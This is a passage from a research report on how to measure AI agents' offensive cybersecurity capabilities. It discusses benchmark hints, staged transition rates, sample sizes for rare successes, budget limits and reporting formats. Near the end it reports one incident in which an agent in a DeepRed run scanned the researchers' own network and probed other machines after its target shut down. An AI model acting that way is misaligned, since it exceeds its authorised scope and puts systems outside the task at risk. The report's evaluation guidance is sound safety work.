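A test can also inflate a score by giving the agent something that an attacker would have to find. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect using 920 tasks built from known flaws in 139 open-source projects. In the full version, an agent receives only a program's code and the tools to build and run it. It has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. In the easier version, the agent also receives a triggering input and the record of the resulting crash, so it only has to repair the code.

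The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model succeeded. Opus 4.5 attempted an early set of 615 tasks, and the other models attempted all 920. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except where stated, $10.

| Result | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, no spending limit | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier version: repaired the flaw | 82.3 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Full version: triggered a flaw | 24.9 | 39.7 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
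| and stopped that crash | 21.9 | 39.5 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| and kept the program working | 19.2 | 37.9 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
| and fixed the flaw the testers had in mind | 7.6 | 15.7 | 26.2 | 22.2 |

Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it had the extra information but completed the whole job on only 19.2% of the tasks. When it triggered a flaw by itself, it went on to make a working repair 77% of the time, close to its rate in the easier version. The bottleneck was therefore finding and triggering the flaw, which the easier version did not require.

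The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, which scored 87.1% with the information and 65.9% without it. The help a test gives therefore inflates some models' scores more than others, so testers can't work out one correction and apply it to later models.

Some help is realistic. An attacker who targets a newly patched flaw can read the patch, so ExploitBench is right to supply it when testing that threat. The same help would be unrealistic in a test of attackers looking for unknown flaws.

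The last row of the table shows how pass/fail scores can err in the opposite direction. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's working repairs did not fix the flaw the testers intended, usually because the model had found a different one. As in ExploitGym, a rule that counted only the intended flaw would miss these successes.

### Hard steps after the last one scored

Repairing code helps defenders, so the CyberGym-E2E result most relevant to an attacker is how often a model triggers a flaw. GPT-5.4 did this on 67.9% of the tasks, but the benchmark scores the attack only as far as the crash. In ExploitGym, where agents start with an input that already triggers a flaw, GPT-5.4 captured a flag on only 7% of the tasks, even with the standard defences off. The two benchmarks use different tasks and limits, so multiplying these figures would not give a reliable rate for the whole attack. But 67.9% alone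 would overstate the danger, because it leaves out the harder part of the attack, which is turning the crash into a working exploit.

### Measuring a skill only in runs that reached it

When an agent fails a long task, it may lack the skill the task is meant to test, or it may never have got far enough to use it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. Their main task is meant to test whether an agent can remember information and use it later. The agent has to find a value on a simulated network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value to reach a final result. Shao and colleagues recorded when the agent first saw the value, and reported how many runs got that far and how many of those succeeded.

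Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5 of 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the value it was supposed to remember. It finished five of the six runs in which it did see the value. From the pass/fail score alone, Flash would seem bad at using information it had seen earlier.

Looking only at runs that reached the value could overstate the skill, because those runs might have been easier or luckier. A second experiment helps rule this out. Flash had often kept trying to log in to one service when it should have explored the web services first. Shao and colleagues therefore created 92 new versions of the task with eight intermediate actions and ran each three times, once with a hint about which service was which, once with an uninformative message of the same length, and once with no message. They repeated the experiment, with the same wording, on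 the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the value, uninformative message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Reached the value, hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished, uninformative message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished, hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished, among all runs that reached the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

With the hint, the older model reached the value much more often, and it then nearly always finished. It evidently had the skill to finish even in runs that would otherwise have failed earlier.

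By contrast, the newer model almost always reached the value without the hint but usually failed afterwards. A graded score that measured progress only up to the value would have ranked the newer model well above the older one, even though the newer model finished less often.

Shao and colleagues do not know why the newer model failed later in the task. They kept the older model's settings, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which may have suited the newer model badly. The tasks are also artificial, and both models come from one developer. Still, the results show that the main obstacle can move between model generations, so testers have to measure transition rates again for each new model.

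### When nearly every attempt fails

DeepRed's checkpoints exaggerate how close the agents came to success, but a pass/fail score would probably have hidden nearly all the differences between the agents because their scores would have clustered near zero. The checkpoints clearly separated the best model from the weakest but could not reliably rank the four that scored between 20% and 22%.

A score of zero also doesn't show that a model's success rate is zero. If a model fails ten independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance, so ten attempts usually won't distinguish them.

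But the difference could matter a great deal to an attacker who can try many times. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one.

Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from p to 2p, using the usual 5% significance level. If successes are rare, the number of attempts they need with each model is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + 2p) / p² ≈ 24/p.

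The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of p, the difference testers are looking for, so rare successes require very large tests. The table uses a fuller version of the formula that also works for common successes.

| Change in success rate | Attempts needed with each model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 82 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
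| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost an average of $204 per attempt. At that price, detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% would cost more than $900,000. Most tests include far fewer attempts than this would require, so they could easily miss a doubling of a rare but dangerous ability.

Small changes are hard to detect even when success is common. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly ran the same agents on 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. With typical variation, detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 runs of the whole benchmark, or 18,000 attempts, for each agent.

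Testers can get more information from the same number of attempts by estimating the success rate of each stage and multiplying the results. For example, a task with four stages and a 30% chance of success at each has an overall rate of 0.8%. After 400 attempts at the whole task, the typical error would be about 55% of the true rate, compared with about 31% after 100 attempts at each stage.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on ten tasks and found that it consistently underestimated how often agents got the right final answer. The true rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks. Counting only runs that completed every stage in order reduced that to one task. The agents had been reaching correct answers by routes the testers had not planned for.

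When a model fails at every stage of a task, how reassuring that is depends on how much progress an attacker loses by failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed a test in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. They calculated how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only ten if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

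An attacker working privately on a copy of a program can often save their progress, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for much of exploit development. Both figures hold only if the agent would do no better in a real attack than it did from the testers' prepared starting points.

### Limits that end a run early

A pass/fail score can also be too low because the agent ran out of money, time or tokens. Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of the CyberGym-E2E tasks with a $10 limit and 62.6% without it. An attacker with a valuable target would be unlikely to stop at $10. Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.4, which is much cheaper per token, by 28 percentage points with the limit and by about three without it, though GPT-5.4 still had its own limit.

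AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrower security tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million. Token limits lower scores most on long tasks, which often matter most for serious harm. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest security task that leading models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14 hours.

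A larger budget doesn't always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. DeepRed's best agent used an average of 57 of its 60 steps, but the agents' lack of progress after step 20 suggests that a higher limit alone would not have helped them much. AISI recommends reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

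### Help that the test leaves out

A pass/fail score can understate danger when an agent is missing one thing that somebody could easily supply. Shao and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 64.4% to 94.3% with a short hint that a user who knew the network could have written. METR (2024) recommended that testers treat an agent's failures differently depending on whether a little more work would probably fix them.

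It can be hard to tell which failures are easy to fix, since the same hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to reach the value. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues had Opus 4.5 retry the tasks it had failed, giving it a summary of its earlier attempt and an explanation of what went wrong. Its overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, so one round of feedback did not fix most of its failures.

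Other failed attempts would succeed only if a person did some of the work, such as the repairs that METR estimated for code that had failed its tests. None of the security benchmarks in this section lets a person finish what the agent started.

Google DeepMind researchers tried to account for human help with a formula. When an agent is stuck, an expert looks through its suggested next actions, starting with the one the model considers most likely, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks suggestion number i, the formula multiplies the agent's estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the expert accepts the first suggestion. Ten such steps would reduce it to about one in a thousand, even if the agent would have succeeded every time without help. Højmark and colleagues found that the method gave estimates far below the true rates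 and was too unreliable for decisions about safety. The method also estimates what the agent could do alone, whereas an uplift study measures what a person could do with its help.

### What a more informative report would contain

Reporting five results together would expose most of these errors. For example, it would clearly distinguish model A, which gets through the bottleneck, from model B, which doesn't and leaves the user with a hard step.

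| Result | Main limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success, with the number of attempts and the budget | Says little when successes are rare | Thousands of attempts to detect a small change |
| Transition rates between stages | Can miss routes that the testers did not expect | Experts to define the stages and check the grading |
| Critical failures | Assumes that the user follows the plan without correcting it | Specialists to read every plan |
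| Work remaining, in hours, for a person of stated skill | Subjective unless someone actually finishes the work | A specialist's time for each sample |
| Results with people of stated skill completing the task | Small groups, and models that may be out of date by publication | Recruiting people and paying for their time |

An average success rate over many tasks does not show how the chance of complete success varies between tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. An agent that averages 50% might always solve half the tasks and never the rest, or it might have an even chance at every one. Given five attempts at each task, the first agent would still solve only half the tasks, but the second would solve 97% of them at least once.

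In practice, agents fall between these extremes. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure matters most for an attacker who can retry in private, and the 15.5% figure for one who has to be confident of succeeding the first time.

Transition rates take much more expert work than a pass/fail score. In DeepRed, people took several hours to grade each run at first and just under an hour once they knew the challenges. The researchers then used one AI model to summarise each run and another to grade the summary. The best pair agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But one summarising model left out so much evidence that the grades based on its summaries agreed with people's grades less often than chance would predict, whichever model did the grading.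 Testers therefore have to check automated grading against a sample graded by hand.

With automated grading, testing all ten models on all ten DeepRed challenges cost only about $70. Stronger agents and harder tasks cost far more, and testing can also put other systems at risk. In one DeepRed run, after the target computer shut down, the agent scanned the researchers' own network and began probing other machines before the researchers stopped it.

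Knowing the critical failures and remaining work makes it easier to judge what an attacker could do with a flawed result, but publishing them in detail can be dangerous. A list of the fatal errors in a virus protocol would help someone correct them. Testers can publish the number of errors and the skill needed to fix them, and share the details only with people who need to check the findings.

Trials with people measure uplift most directly and usually cost the most. With full attendance, the 153 participants in Active Site's laboratory trial would have spent almost 24,000 hours in total, and the trial was still too small to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success. Few developers could repeat that for every model. Developers could instead run the cheaper tests on every model and save trials with people for models that pass a bottleneck that stopped earlier ones. This would miss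 a model that explains the bottleneck step well but can't do it alone, so some trials should also include models that still fail that step.
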